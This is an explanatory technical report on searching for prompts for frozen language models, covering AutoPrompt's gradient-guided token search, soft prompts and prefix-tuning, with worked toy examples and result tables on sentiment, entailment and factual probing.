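# Prompt optimisation without changing model weights: AutoPrompt, RLPrompt and GrIPS

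## What it means to search for a prompt

A prompt is the text given to a language model along with the input. Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for a prompt that makes the model better at some task. A prompt's wording matters more than one might expect, and people are not good at guessing which wording will work. In *AUTOPROMPT* (2020), Shin, Razeghi and colleagues had the language model RoBERTa judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The model got 85.2% right when each sentence was followed by "this movie was" and a blank to fill. Accuracy rose to 91.4% when an algorithm replaced those words with "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and also chose which answers would count as positive.

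The usual alternative to prompt search is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning changes the model and produces another large file for every task, while a prompt search changes only the prompt. AutoPrompt and two methods that followed it in 2022, RLPrompt and GrIPS, differ in how they search for a prompt and in how much access to the model they need.

### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

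A language model takes in and puts out tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most tokens in English are whole words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens available to it. BERT, an early English model, has 30,000, and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa has 250,000.

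The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning (768 numbers in BERT). Tokens with similar meanings get similar lists. The model then passes the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic, and the constants in that arithmetic are its weights. Training sets the weights, and prompting does not change them. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the temporary activity in the network, and that whatever the model learns from it is lost when the conversation ends. Every method described here works on a frozen model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed during the search for a prompt.

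Training relies on gradients, and so do some prompt searches. If a number measures how wrong the model is, the gradient has one entry for each adjustable quantity, giving how fast that number would grow if that quantity alone went up slightly. To reduce the error, training moves each quantity slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry. The *Logistic Regression* chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* compares this to a hiker in a canyon finding the steepest slope and walking down it. In its worked example, three quantities start at 0 and have gradient entries of −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, they move to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

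The same calculation works on the embeddings of a prompt, which are lists of numbers and can be changed slightly. The main difficulty in prompt search is that tokens can't be changed this way. The vocabulary has no token one per cent of the way from "good" to "great", and a slightly shifted embedding of "good" generally isn't the embedding of any token.

Computing gradients also requires the model's weights. Some developers publish theirs, so anyone with the hardware can compute gradients on these open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and offer the model only through a web page or an API, a service that programs can call, and these services do not normally provide gradients.

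### Filling a blank and continuing a text

To have a model classify the review "food is delicious" as positive or negative, one words the input differently depending on the model's type.

A masked model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, learns by predicting hidden tokens in a sentence from the tokens on both sides. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "lunch was delicious" becomes "lunch was ____". A left-to-right model, such as those in the GPT family, learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, and writes text by doing so repeatedly. Left-to-right models are far more common today. Masked models are generally smaller, and people use them to interpret text rather than write it.

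For a masked model, then, the review can become:

food is delicious. It was ____.

A left-to-right model would receive "food is delicious. It was" and predict what comes next. This looks almost the same as the masked model's prompt because the blank there is at the end. But one common layout for sorting news by topic puts the blank first, as in "____ News:" followed by the article, and a left-to-right model cannot use it. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu et al., 2021) calls the fill-in-the-blank form a cloze prompt and the left-to-right form a prefix prompt. *The Prompt Report* (2024) makes the same distinction and associates cloze prompts mostly with earlier models like BERT and prefix prompts with modern ones. Much of the early work on prompt search used masked models with a few hundred million weights, so its results come from models far smaller than current ones.

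The template is the fixed layout that determines where the input, the searched tokens and the answer go. In *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the template for classification is the input, then the prompt, then a blank for the answer. *AutoPrompt* calls the tokens it searches for trigger tokens. These tokens are the same for every input of a task, so two different reviews would both get "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

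The model's output at the blank is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and somebody must turn this into "positive" or "negative". That is the job of the label words. If "great" stands for positive and "terrible" for negative, one compares those two probabilities and ignores the rest. The model may well give more probability to "good" or "tasty" than to either; it makes no difference. Shin and colleagues allow several label words for each answer and add up their probabilities:

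$$P(\text{positive}) = \sum_{w \,\in\, W_{\text{positive}}} P(\text{blank} = w)$$

Here $W_{\text{positive}}$ is the set of words that count as positive. In one example from AutoPrompt, it includes "marvelous" and, less obviously, "Cris" and "philanthrop".

The choice of label words greatly affects accuracy, even when the prompt stays the same. Deng and colleagues kept a hand-written prompt for film reviews and changed only the label words. Accuracy was 82.8% with "terrible" and "great", 79.7% with "bad" and "good", and 76.8% with "negative" and "positive", the pair most people would probably try first.

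A prompt can also be an instruction, such as "Classify the review as positive or negative", which suits models further trained to follow instructions. Both the instruction and the string of trigger tokens are discrete prompts, which consist of actual tokens, so one can write them down and paste them into any model. A soft prompt instead consists of freely adjustable vectors, used in place of a prompt's token embeddings, that need not match any token.

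### The problem as a formula

Deng and colleagues write the search for a discrete prompt like this:

$$\max_{z \,\in\, V^T} R\big(y_{LM}(z, x)\big)$$

The prompt $z$ is a sequence of $T$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$, and $V^T$ is the set of all such sequences. The input $x$ is the review, and $y_{LM}(z, x)$ is the frozen model's output given the prompt and the review. $R$ scores that output, and the task is to find the $z$ with the highest score. A prompt that always produced "great" would work for "food is delicious" but fail on negative reviews, so in practice one averages $R$ over a set of examples with known answers.

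$R$ can be as simple as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes the average equal to accuracy. With 32 examples, accuracy moves in steps of about three percentage points, so many prompts will tie. The probability of the correct label is a finer measure, since it rises when a prompt brings the model closer to the right answer, even if the model still gets it wrong. But Deng and colleagues warn that a search that rewards probability alone may settle on prompts that push the model towards one answer whatever the input.

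Trying every prompt is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of five, there are

$$50{,}000^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$$

possible prompts. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need roughly ten billion years, and each test means running the model on all the examples. Every further token multiplies the number by 50,000.

Actual searches cover almost none of the possible prompts. For five-token prompts, Deng and colleagues trained for 12,000 steps with 16 prompts in each, so they tried at most 192,000. GrIPS edits an existing instruction instead of building a prompt token by token, and with its default settings it tries at most 50 edited versions. A search can show that its prompt beat the others it tried, and perhaps a hand-written one, but not that it is the best possible prompt.

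### Training, development and test examples

A search that compares many prompts on the same examples will select partly for luck. If 50 prompts would each get 60% right in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best score on 100 examples would be about 71%. Real candidates resemble one another and share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the winner's score on the examples used to select it is still too high.

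Researchers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training examples to guide the search, the development (or validation) examples to choose among the prompts it found, and the test examples only to measure the chosen prompt. If the test set influences any choice along the way, it no longer measures how the prompt will do on new inputs. Shin and colleagues use one batch of training examples to propose new trigger tokens and a separate batch to compare them. They then use development data to pick the best prompt from the whole search, and report its accuracy on a withheld test set.

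*GrIPS* (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler arrangement, comparing candidate prompts on a single score set of 100 labelled examples that serves as both training and development data and is separate from the test set. "Score set" can also describe the examples on which any other search compares its prompts.

An accuracy figure also needs a baseline for comparison. The lowest reasonable one is the majority baseline, the accuracy from always giving the most common answer. In SICK-E, a set of sentence pairs that a model must label as entailment, contradiction or neutral, 56.7% of the pairs are neutral. AutoPrompt with RoBERTa reached 65.0% there, only 8.3 points above the baseline. On a version with equal numbers of each label, the baseline falls to 33.3%, and the same method reached 69.3%.

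A baseline can change how we interpret a result. On eight classification tasks, GrIPS raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right model with 1.5 billion weights, by 9.36 points to 58.90%. This was still slightly below the 59.83% from the majority baseline, which ignores the input and always predicts the most common label.

### The methods and what each one requires

The first prompts were hand-written. In 2019 Radford and colleagues obtained summaries by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of an article, and Petroni and colleagues rewrote facts as fill-in-the-blank questions to see what a model knew. By 2020 Jiang and colleagues were mining prompts from large bodies of text and paraphrasing them automatically. AutoPrompt, from the same year, used gradients to choose the tokens. Soft prompts followed in 2021, when Li and Liang argued in *Prefix-Tuning* that vectors can express strictly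 more than tokens and are easier to optimise. GrIPS and RLPrompt, both from 2022, returned to real tokens and did not use the model's gradients. Language models then began writing the prompts themselves, starting with Automatic Prompt Engineer, in which a model generates candidate prompts and ranks them. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) includes a later system, ProTeGi, which uses a model's written feedback on a prompt in place of a gradient. Mined prompts and AutoPrompt both came before *Prefix-Tuning*, although the history in *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) runs from vectors to text. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorts the field into soft prompts, reinforcement learning, heuristic search and language models as optimisers.

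This report calls the last group instruction optimisers. These methods use a language model to propose rewritten instructions, then choose which to keep by scoring them on labelled examples. The table shows what each approach needs. The example counts come from the original experiments, except those for soft prompts, which come from a comparison by Deng and colleagues.

| Method | Needs from the frozen model | Labelled examples | Returns |
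|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | Gradients, and therefore the weights | Full training sets; also runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 | A few trigger tokens, rarely readable |
| Soft prompts | Gradients, and therefore the weights | 16 per class to train, 16 per class to validate | Vectors that fit only that model |
| RLPrompt | Output probabilities of the label words | 16 per class to train, 16 per class to validate | Two or five tokens, usually gibberish |
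| GrIPS | Only its answers | 100; a run with 20 gave a smaller gain | An edited version of the starting instruction |
| Instruction optimisers | Only its output text | No fixed number; enough to score candidates | A rewritten instruction in ordinary language |

Some of these entries need qualification. RLPrompt uses gradients, but only inside its own small network that writes the prompts, and it needs none from the model that receives them. It needs probabilities only for classification. For rewriting sentences in another style, Deng and colleagues scored the generated text and needed no paired examples of input and correct output. GrIPS needs only the predicted labels for its score, though Prasad and colleagues obtained those labels by comparing the probabilities of the label words, which OpenAI's API returned at the time. Soft prompts can also be tuned without gradients, but the model must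 still accept vectors as input, which a text-only API does not allow.

Which methods someone can use therefore depends on their access to the model. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machine can use all five, while someone who can only send text to a model and read the reply can use GrIPS and the instruction optimisers, or search on an open model and try the resulting tokens on the closed one.

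## Searching token by token with gradients: AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt builds a prompt by replacing one token at a time. Testing the whole vocabulary at every replacement would take too long, so the method uses a gradient to pick a short list of promising tokens and tests only those.

The shortcut is older than prompt optimisation. HotFlip, a 2018 method, swapped in whichever token the gradient ranked first. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) built on HotFlip to find short strings that make language models go wrong on almost any input. Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh worked on both that paper and AutoPrompt, which looks for tokens that make a model right more often. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on a related search, AutoPrompt improved on HotFlip by testing several candidates at each step instead of one.

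### The procedure

The search begins with a template. For film reviews Shin and colleagues put the review first, then the trigger tokens, then the blank. For pairs of sentences, the blank and the trigger tokens go between the two. Every trigger token starts out as the mask token, the placeholder that stands for a hidden word in masked models, so the first prompt contains no information about the task. The search then repeats these steps:

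1. Run a batch of training examples through the frozen model with the current prompt. Compute the gradient of the right answers' log-probability with respect to the embedding of one trigger token.
2. Use this gradient to estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the log-probability would rise if that token took the position. Keep the $k$ tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Put each of these $k$ candidates into the prompt in turn and run the model on a second batch of training examples. Keep the candidate that gives the right answers the highest probability.
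4. Measure the new prompt on the development data, and record it if it is the best so far.

After a fixed number of rounds, the search returns the best prompt it recorded, which may not be the last one. The log-probability is never above 0, and values closer to 0 are better.

The second batch is the score set for that round. It corrects the estimates from step 2, which can be badly wrong, and makes a token less likely to win just because it happened to suit the first batch.

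Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2021) describe their own implementation of AutoPrompt in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*. In each round, they pick a random position to change, and they leave the prompt unchanged if no candidate improves on it.

The original experiments used masked models, but the procedure also applies to left-to-right models as long as the blank comes at the end.

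### Where the ranking comes from

Call the log-probability of the right answers $S$, and let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token now in position $j$. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of $S$ with respect to $e_j$. If the slope stayed the same however far one moved, replacing the current token with a token $w$, whose embedding is $e_w$, would give

$$S_{\text{new}} \approx S_{\text{old}} + (e_w - e_j)\cdot g_j$$

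The dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. This is a first-order approximation, which means that it treats the curved surface of $S$ as a flat slope with the steepness found at the current token. Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}} \approx e_w\cdot g_j - e_j\cdot g_j$$

The last term contains only the current token. It is the same for every candidate $w$, so it can't affect which candidates come first, and AutoPrompt leaves it out:

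$$V_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in V}{\text{top-}k}\,\big[\,e_w\cdot g_j\,\big]$$

Without the missing term, one can rank the candidates against each other but can't estimate whether the top-ranked one would do better than the token already there. AutoPrompt doesn't need this estimate from the gradient, because step 3 runs the model anyway.

Shin and colleagues maximise a log-probability, so they choose the tokens with the largest dot products. Many programs instead minimise a loss, a number that goes down as the model improves, so they must choose the smallest. The formula printed by Ushio and colleagues is missing a minus sign. It takes the largest dot products with the gradient of a loss, which selects the wrong tokens.

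A toy example shows both how the ranking works and how it fails. Suppose that embeddings have two numbers instead of 768, and that the prompt has a single trigger position, which now holds the mask token with embedding $(0.5, 0.5)$. Let the model give the right answer a log-probability of

$$S(x, y) = -(x-1)^2 - (y+0.5)^2$$

when the token in that position has embedding $(x, y)$. For the mask token $S$ is −1.25, a probability of about 29%, and the gradient is $(1, -2)$. Raising the first number slightly helps, and raising the second hurts twice as much. The vocabulary has four other tokens.

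| Token | Embedding | Dot product with gradient | Estimated change in $S$ | True change in $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token (current) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone | (2.0, −1.0) | 4.0 | +4.5 | 0 |
| totally | (1.0, 0.0) | 1.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| dialogue | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.75 |
| lamp | (0.0, 1.0) | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

The third and fourth columns differ by 0.5 in every row, so they rank the tokens in the same order. "Clone" comes first by a wide margin, but its estimate would bring $S$ to 3.25, which is impossible for a log-probability, and the true change is zero. Its embedding lies in a good direction but so far out that it overshoots the peak, and $S$ ends up equally low on the other side. "Totally" has a smaller estimate but raises the probability of the right answer from 29% to 78%.

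With $k = 1$, the search would test only "Clone" and find no improvement, but with $k = 2$ it would find "totally". According to *GlitchMiner*, the approximation becomes less accurate with distance from the current token, and a vocabulary has few tokens close to any given one.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested how accurate these estimates are in Gemma 2 2B, a small left-to-right model. It searched for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature, which is a different goal from AutoPrompt's, but it used essentially the same gradient estimate. It drew replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and measured the effect of each. Helpful replacements came almost evenly from all parts of the ranking, so a high rank made a token only slightly more likely to help. However, a disproportionate share of the total gain came from the highest ranks.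 Some of the tokens that the gradient ranked lowest also helped, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

So the gradient ranks individual tokens poorly, but a short list from the top of its ranking is still much more likely to contain a very good token than a random list of the same length. Step 3 is therefore the essential part of the method. It also means that a search with a short list will regularly miss good tokens, and running it longer may not find them.

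### What it costs

A forward pass runs the model on a batch and gets its output. A backward pass works back through the same layers to get the gradient, and takes somewhat more computation. Each round of AutoPrompt needs one of each, plus $k$ further forward passes to test the candidates. Ranking the vocabulary takes one dot product per token, and Wallace and colleagues found that computing all of them took less computation than a single forward pass.

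RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. With $k = 100$, a round takes roughly a hundred passes instead of the 50,000 needed to test every token, so the gradient cuts the work by a factor of nearly 500. For film reviews, the example settings on Shin and colleagues' code page use 100 candidates and 180 rounds, which makes 18,000 tests of a changed prompt, compared with nine million if every token were tested. For factual questions, they use only 10 candidates but 1,000 rounds.

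The search is still slow. The sentiment experiments took two days on eight NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics cards, partly because Shin and colleagues repeated the search for many combinations of settings: 10 or 100 candidates, three to six trigger tokens, and one, three or five label words per answer. Ushio and colleagues spent about a week on a single V100, a data-centre card, to find a prompt with AutoPrompt, compared with three to four hours on the same card for P-tuning, a method that adjusts a soft prompt. Their AutoPrompt search had only 50 rounds with 50 candidates, but they recomputed the loss over the whole training set in each round instead of using one batch. The size of the score set is therefore the first thing to check when a search takes too long.

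AutoPrompt's slow search did not always find a better prompt than people could write by hand. Ushio and colleagues wanted a prompt that would make RoBERTa represent the relation between two words, such as "Paris" and "France". The best of five hand-written prompts did better than the AutoPrompt one on every one of their analogy tests. On questions from the American SAT exam, the hand-written prompt scored 69.5%, AutoPrompt 61.0% and P-tuning 54.0%. They trained the model further with each prompt before testing it, so these scores are not a clean comparison of prompts on a frozen model.

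### Choosing the label words

As well as finding trigger tokens, AutoPrompt has to choose which words at the blank count as which answer when the task is classification. It chooses these words first, while every trigger token is still a mask token.

A masked language model computes a list of numbers, $h$, that summarises what belongs in the blank. It also has a list for each token in its vocabulary, the output embedding $w_{\text{out}}$, and it gives a token a high probability when $w_{\text{out}} \cdot h$ is large. Shin and colleagues use this in two steps.

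In the first, they run the training examples through the model and collect $h$ for each. They then train a logistic classifier, the simplest standard kind, to predict the label from $h$. For each label it learns a list of weights $y$ and a constant $\beta_y$:

$$P(y \mid h) \propto \exp(h\cdot y + \beta_y)$$

In the second step, AutoPrompt gives the trained classifier a word's output embedding in place of $h$. The word's score is the probability the classifier assigns to this input being positive. The $k$ words with the highest scores for a label become its label words. This $k$ is set separately from the number of candidate tokens.

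The substitution works because the model scores each word by the dot product of its output embedding with $h$. A word that the model often predicts for positive reviews therefore has an output embedding that points in a similar direction to the $h$ of those reviews, and the classifier has learned to recognise that direction.

Some of the resulting words are ones a person would choose. For RoBERTa on film reviews, the positive words include "wonderful" and "visionary", and the negative ones include "worse", "sucked" and "incompetence". For sentence pairs, where the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the code page lists "Only", "Didn" and "BUT" for contradiction, "Taiwan", "Ara" and "abet" for entailment, and "icy", "oder" and "agna" for neutral. Apparently only contradiction has ordinary words that signal it. RoBERTa's "contradiction"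 answers were also the most accurate, with 84.9% correct on a balanced test set, against 65.1% for entailment and 57.3% for neutral. Shin and colleagues suggest that the method suits concepts that are easy to express in words.

Using three label words per answer instead of one raised validation accuracy on film reviews by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa. Changing the number of trigger tokens made little difference.

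The hand-written prompt for film reviews had one label word for each answer, "terrible" and "fantastic", while AutoPrompt could use up to five for each. RoBERTa scored 6.2 points higher with AutoPrompt than with the hand-written prompt, but it gained 10 points from the extra label words. With one label word per answer, the searched prompt might well have done worse than the hand-written one. Shin and colleagues did not try the hand-written prompt with several label words, so their results can't separate the effect of the trigger tokens from the effect of the label words.

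### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

The models in these experiments were BERT, with 110 million weights, and RoBERTa, with 355 million, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

On SST-2, the set of film reviews, AutoPrompt raised BERT's accuracy from 63.2% with the hand-written prompt to 82.3%, and RoBERTa's from 85.2% to 91.4%. Fine-tuning gave 93.5% and 96.7%. A linear probe, which takes less compute than fine-tuning because it trains only a simple classifier on the frozen model's internal outputs, reached 83.4% for BERT, slightly better than AutoPrompt, and 88.8% for RoBERTa, slightly worse.

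The sentence pairs come from the standard version of SICK-E, a balanced version with all three labels, and a balanced version with only contradiction and entailment.

| Version | Model | Majority baseline | Linear probe | AutoPrompt | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | BERT | 56.7 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 86.7 |
| Standard | RoBERTa | 56.7 | 72.6 | 65.0 | 86.7 |
| Balanced, three labels | BERT | 33.3 | 49.5 | 55.4 | 84.0 |
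| Balanced, three labels | RoBERTa | 33.3 | 49.4 | 69.3 | 84.0 |
| Balanced, two labels | BERT | 50.0 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 95.6 |
| Balanced, two labels | RoBERTa | 50.0 | 91.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

On the standard version, BERT's prompt scores 5.6 points above the majority baseline, and the linear probe beats the prompt for both models. The paper describes AutoPrompt's accuracy as comparable to or higher than the probe's, but this is clearly true only on the balanced three-label version, where RoBERTa's prompt beats the probe by almost 20 points. The paper also calls the two-label result comparable to fine-tuned BERT, though the better of the two prompts is 8.3 points behind.

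Imbalanced training data probably explain the poor results on the standard version. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that when the data are imbalanced, the prompts often just make the most common label more likely, and they suggest rebalancing them. If most examples are neutral, always favouring "neutral" works fairly well, and a search that makes one small change at a time can easily get stuck on that strategy.

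The published version of the paper reported that, with hundreds to thousands of training examples, AutoPrompt did substantially better than fine-tuning RoBERTa. A bug affected these results, and Shin and colleagues later corrected them. In the corrected version, fine-tuning does better on film reviews, while AutoPrompt can still do better on sentence pairs. Descriptions of AutoPrompt based on the original version may repeat the stronger claim.

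### Results on facts

AutoPrompt's best-known result is on retrieving facts from BERT. It comes from LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test by Petroni and colleagues, which has items such as "Obama was born in ____" and covers 41 relations, including place of birth, employer and official language. The usual measure is precision-at-1, the share of facts for which the model's most probable word is correct. The answer is itself a token, so there is no need to search for label words.

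Petroni and colleagues' hand-written prompts scored 31.1% with BERT. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang et al., 2020) used mined and paraphrased prompts, and reached 34.1% with the best single prompt for each relation and 39.6% by combining the answers from many prompts. AutoPrompt reached 43.3% with one prompt of seven trigger tokens per relation, and 42.9% with five.

The comparison is uneven because AutoPrompt had up to 1,000 training facts for each relation, all outside the test set, while the hand-written prompts had none. Some of the gain may therefore come from the training facts rather than from what BERT had already stored.

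The average also covers large differences between relations. The biggest gains came where the hand-written prompt was vague. "Plays ____ music", meant to get the genre a musician plays, was right 0.75% of the time, while AutoPrompt's five tokens for the same relation were right 55.4% of the time. On a slightly different selection of facts, AutoPrompt gave BERT the prompt "freaking genre orchestra fiction acid". This is ungrammatical, but it contains the word "genre", which the hand-written prompt lacked.

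AutoPrompt could do worse than a hand-written prompt that was already precise. "Is the capital of", with a city before it and a blank after it, got 73.9%, while AutoPrompt's prompt got 40.2%. In Shin and colleagues' breakdown, the hand-written prompt was better for six of the 41 relations, and this was the largest loss. This relation had only 310 training facts, compared with 1,000 for most, but a small training set did not always make AutoPrompt worse. The official-language relation had 311, and there AutoPrompt improved on the hand-written prompt, from 54.6% to 62.6%. The search starts from mask tokens rather than the hand-written prompt, so it is not guaranteed to match that prompt's accuracy. A simple remedy is to score both prompts on the development data and keep the better one.

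A search over trigger tokens can also raise accuracy by putting the answer in the prompt. If many of the training facts have the same answer, including it may make the model repeat it. Shin and colleagues therefore barred proper nouns, and any token that appears as a correct answer in the training data, from the prompts for facts. Some proper nouns still got through, such as "Trump" in RoBERTa's prompt for the instrument a person plays and "Liverpool" in its prompt for a player's position. Such a ban also cannot stop a prompt from favouring common answers indirectly, through words associated with them.

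### Reading the sentence or remembering the answer

A further experiment tested relation extraction, which programs use to build databases from text. The model received the subject of a fact and a sentence stating it, and had to give the answer. BERT with AutoPrompt's prompts was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 58.0% for a supervised system from 2017 that was trained for the task.

A model can do well on this without reading the sentence if it remembers the fact from training. To check for this, Shin and colleagues falsified the sentences. In one, they changed the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, so that "Yorkshire" became the right answer. They then searched for new prompts on the falsified data.

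| System | Original sentences | Falsified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised system (2017) | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| BERT, hand-written prompts | 69.1 | 28.0 |
| BERT, mined and paraphrased prompts | 76.6 | 30.8 |
| BERT, AutoPrompt | 90.7 | 56.4 |
| RoBERTa, AutoPrompt | 60.3 | 29.0 |

BERT's score with AutoPrompt fell by 34 points, to slightly below the supervised system's, which hardly changed. Much of the original 90.7% came from BERT recalling facts from training rather than using the sentence. Still, AutoPrompt's prompts scored about twice as high on the falsified sentences as the other prompts for BERT, so they got the model to use the sentence more often.

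Anyone searching for a prompt that extracts information from documents can easily repeat this check by changing the answers in a copy of the test documents and measuring accuracy again. A large drop means that the model will be unreliable on documents that contain new information.

### Limits, and a later version

Shin and colleagues list several weaknesses besides the trouble with unbalanced data. AutoPrompt needs labelled examples, whereas writing a prompt by hand only requires understanding the task. The prompts it finds are hard to interpret. On two other tasks, detecting paraphrased questions and a small entailment test called RTE, neither their hand-written prompts nor the searched ones did much better than chance. The search is also sometimes brittle because it is greedy, always taking the best single replacement.

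A greedy search can get stuck when no single replacement helps but changing two tokens together would. To measure how much this matters, Cardoso and colleagues ran their own token search on Gemma several times from the same prompt. The final scores typically differed by a fifth of the highest score that ordinary text achieved. The result depended heavily on the random choices made during each run, which is a good reason to run such a search several times.

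Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, try to fix both the greedy search and the nonsensical prompts. They still rank replacement tokens by gradient, but their score adds the log-probability of the prompt itself as a piece of text to the log-probability of the right outputs, so a string of unrelated words is heavily penalised. They also choose replacements partly at random and sometimes accept a worse prompt. They run several searches in parallel, some much more willing to accept worse prompts than others, and occasionally exchange prompts between them. A search that gets stuck can then continue from a better prompt found by one that explored more widely.

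Using four examples of English sentences turned into classical Chinese, and a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, Zhou and Ou's search found a Chinese prompt that means "Write it as a simple ancient Chinese expression". AutoPrompt's prompts are not readable sentences like this one. In a larger test with a model of seven billion weights, they used the search to improve instructions written by Automatic Prompt Engineer. Average accuracy over 24 small tasks rose from 60.0% to 63.2%, with the largest gains on tasks where the starting instruction had described the task wrongly. On some tasks accuracy fell even as the prompt's score improved, because the search had fitted the prompt too closely to a handful of examples. Zhou and Ou also say that the method still needs a lot of computation.

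## Tuning the prompt as vectors instead of words

AutoPrompt is slow and gets stuck largely because it has to swap one real token for another. A soft prompt consists of vectors that don't have to match real tokens, so ordinary gradient descent can tune it.

### How the tuning works

A model first looks up the embedding of each input token, and everything after that step works on embeddings. One can therefore skip the lookup for part of the input and supply lists of numbers, or vectors, instead. Tuning them takes four steps:

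1. Choose how many vectors to use and give them starting values, either random numbers or the embeddings of real words.
2. Put the vectors in front of the embeddings of a batch of training inputs, and run the frozen model on the whole sequence.
3. Compute the gradient of the right answers' log-probability with respect to the vectors.
4. Move every number in the vectors slightly in the direction that raises the log-probability, and repeat from step 2.

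The problem as a formula is

$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{(x,\,y)} \log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}\big(y \mid [P;\,E(x)]\big)$$

where $P$ holds the vectors, $E(x)$ the embeddings of the input $x$, and $[P; E(x)]$ is one followed by the other. The weights $\theta$ appear in the formula, but the search changes only $P$.

In the toy example used for AutoPrompt, the mask token gave the right answer a probability of 29%, and the best available token, "totally", raised it to 78%. Gradient descent can instead adjust the vector directly, starting from the mask token's embedding, (0.5, 0.5), with a step size of 0.1. The first step moves the vector to (0.6, 0.3) and raises the probability to 45%. The second moves it to (0.68, 0.14) and raises the probability to 60%. After ten steps the probability is about 99%, and the vector is close to (1, −0.5), which doesn't match any token's embedding. Each step takes one forward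 and one backward pass, while AutoPrompt needs up to a hundred additional forward passes per round to test its candidates.

A soft prompt is small. A suitable size for T5-large, a Google text-to-text model with 770 million weights, is 20 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. That makes 20,480 adjustable numbers, or about 80 kilobytes. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, using more than 20 vectors brings this model no further gain.

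### Vectors at the input or at every layer

The method described so far is called prompt tuning. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tested it on five sizes of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion weights, using SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English comprehension tasks. Fine-tuning did better on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed with size and disappeared at 11 billion. The reported scores are probably a little high because they come from the same development data that the researchers used to decide when to stop training.

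The number of vectors and their starting values also mattered less in larger models. The largest model did well with a single vector, almost regardless of its starting values. Smaller models needed about 20 vectors and did best when these started from the embeddings of the label words.

The frozen model must also be suited to prompting. T5 was originally trained to fill marked gaps in text, so Lester and colleagues trained it for another 100,000 steps to continue ordinary text before freezing it. Without this extra training, the mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks because they never produced a valid label.

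Prefix-tuning trains vectors for the prompt's positions at every layer of the model, whereas prompt tuning trains only the input vectors and lets the model compute its own values from the second layer on. Prefix-tuning therefore has more parameters to train. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang used about 250,000 to make GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million weights, turn restaurant data into sentences. Training the vectors directly was unstable, so they used a large extra network to generate them during training and discarded it afterwards.

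Li and Liang also tried tuning vectors only at the input. On BLEU, which scores overlap with human-written sentences from 0 to 100, prefix-tuning reached 69.7, ten input vectors 62.2 and a single one 48.1. They concluded that tuning only the input is not expressive enough. This fits the results of Lester and colleagues for small models, but not for their largest. The tasks also differ, since Lester and colleagues used SuperGLUE, which mostly requires short answers rather than whole sentences.

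Both methods seem to do better than fine-tuning on inputs unlike the training data. After training on questions about Wikipedia, the 11-billion-weight T5 scored 66.8 on questions about school textbooks with prompt tuning and 54.3 with fine-tuning. Prompt tuning was ahead by about a point or less on three other question sets, and fine-tuning was slightly better on two more.

### Facts, and answers learned from the training data

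OptiPrompt applies the idea to the LAMA facts on which Shin and colleagues tested AutoPrompt. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) replaced AutoPrompt's five trigger tokens with five vectors, which for BERT means 3,840 numbers per relation. Accuracy rose from 42.2% with AutoPrompt's prompts to 47.6%, and to 48.6% when the vectors started from the words of the hand-written prompt. On capital cities, however, accuracy fell from 68.0% with the hand-written prompts to 59.6% with vectors that started from them.

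Zhong and colleagues then asked how much of this accuracy came from the training facts instead of from BERT. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on these facts without a language model, predicted 24.6% of the test facts correctly. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. OptiPrompt even got some facts right using a copy of BERT with random weights, which contains no learned facts.

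They called a fact easy if the word counter could predict it, or if BERT could after they randomised some or all of its weights and trained it on the same training facts. About three in ten facts were easy.

| Prompts for BERT | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined and paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

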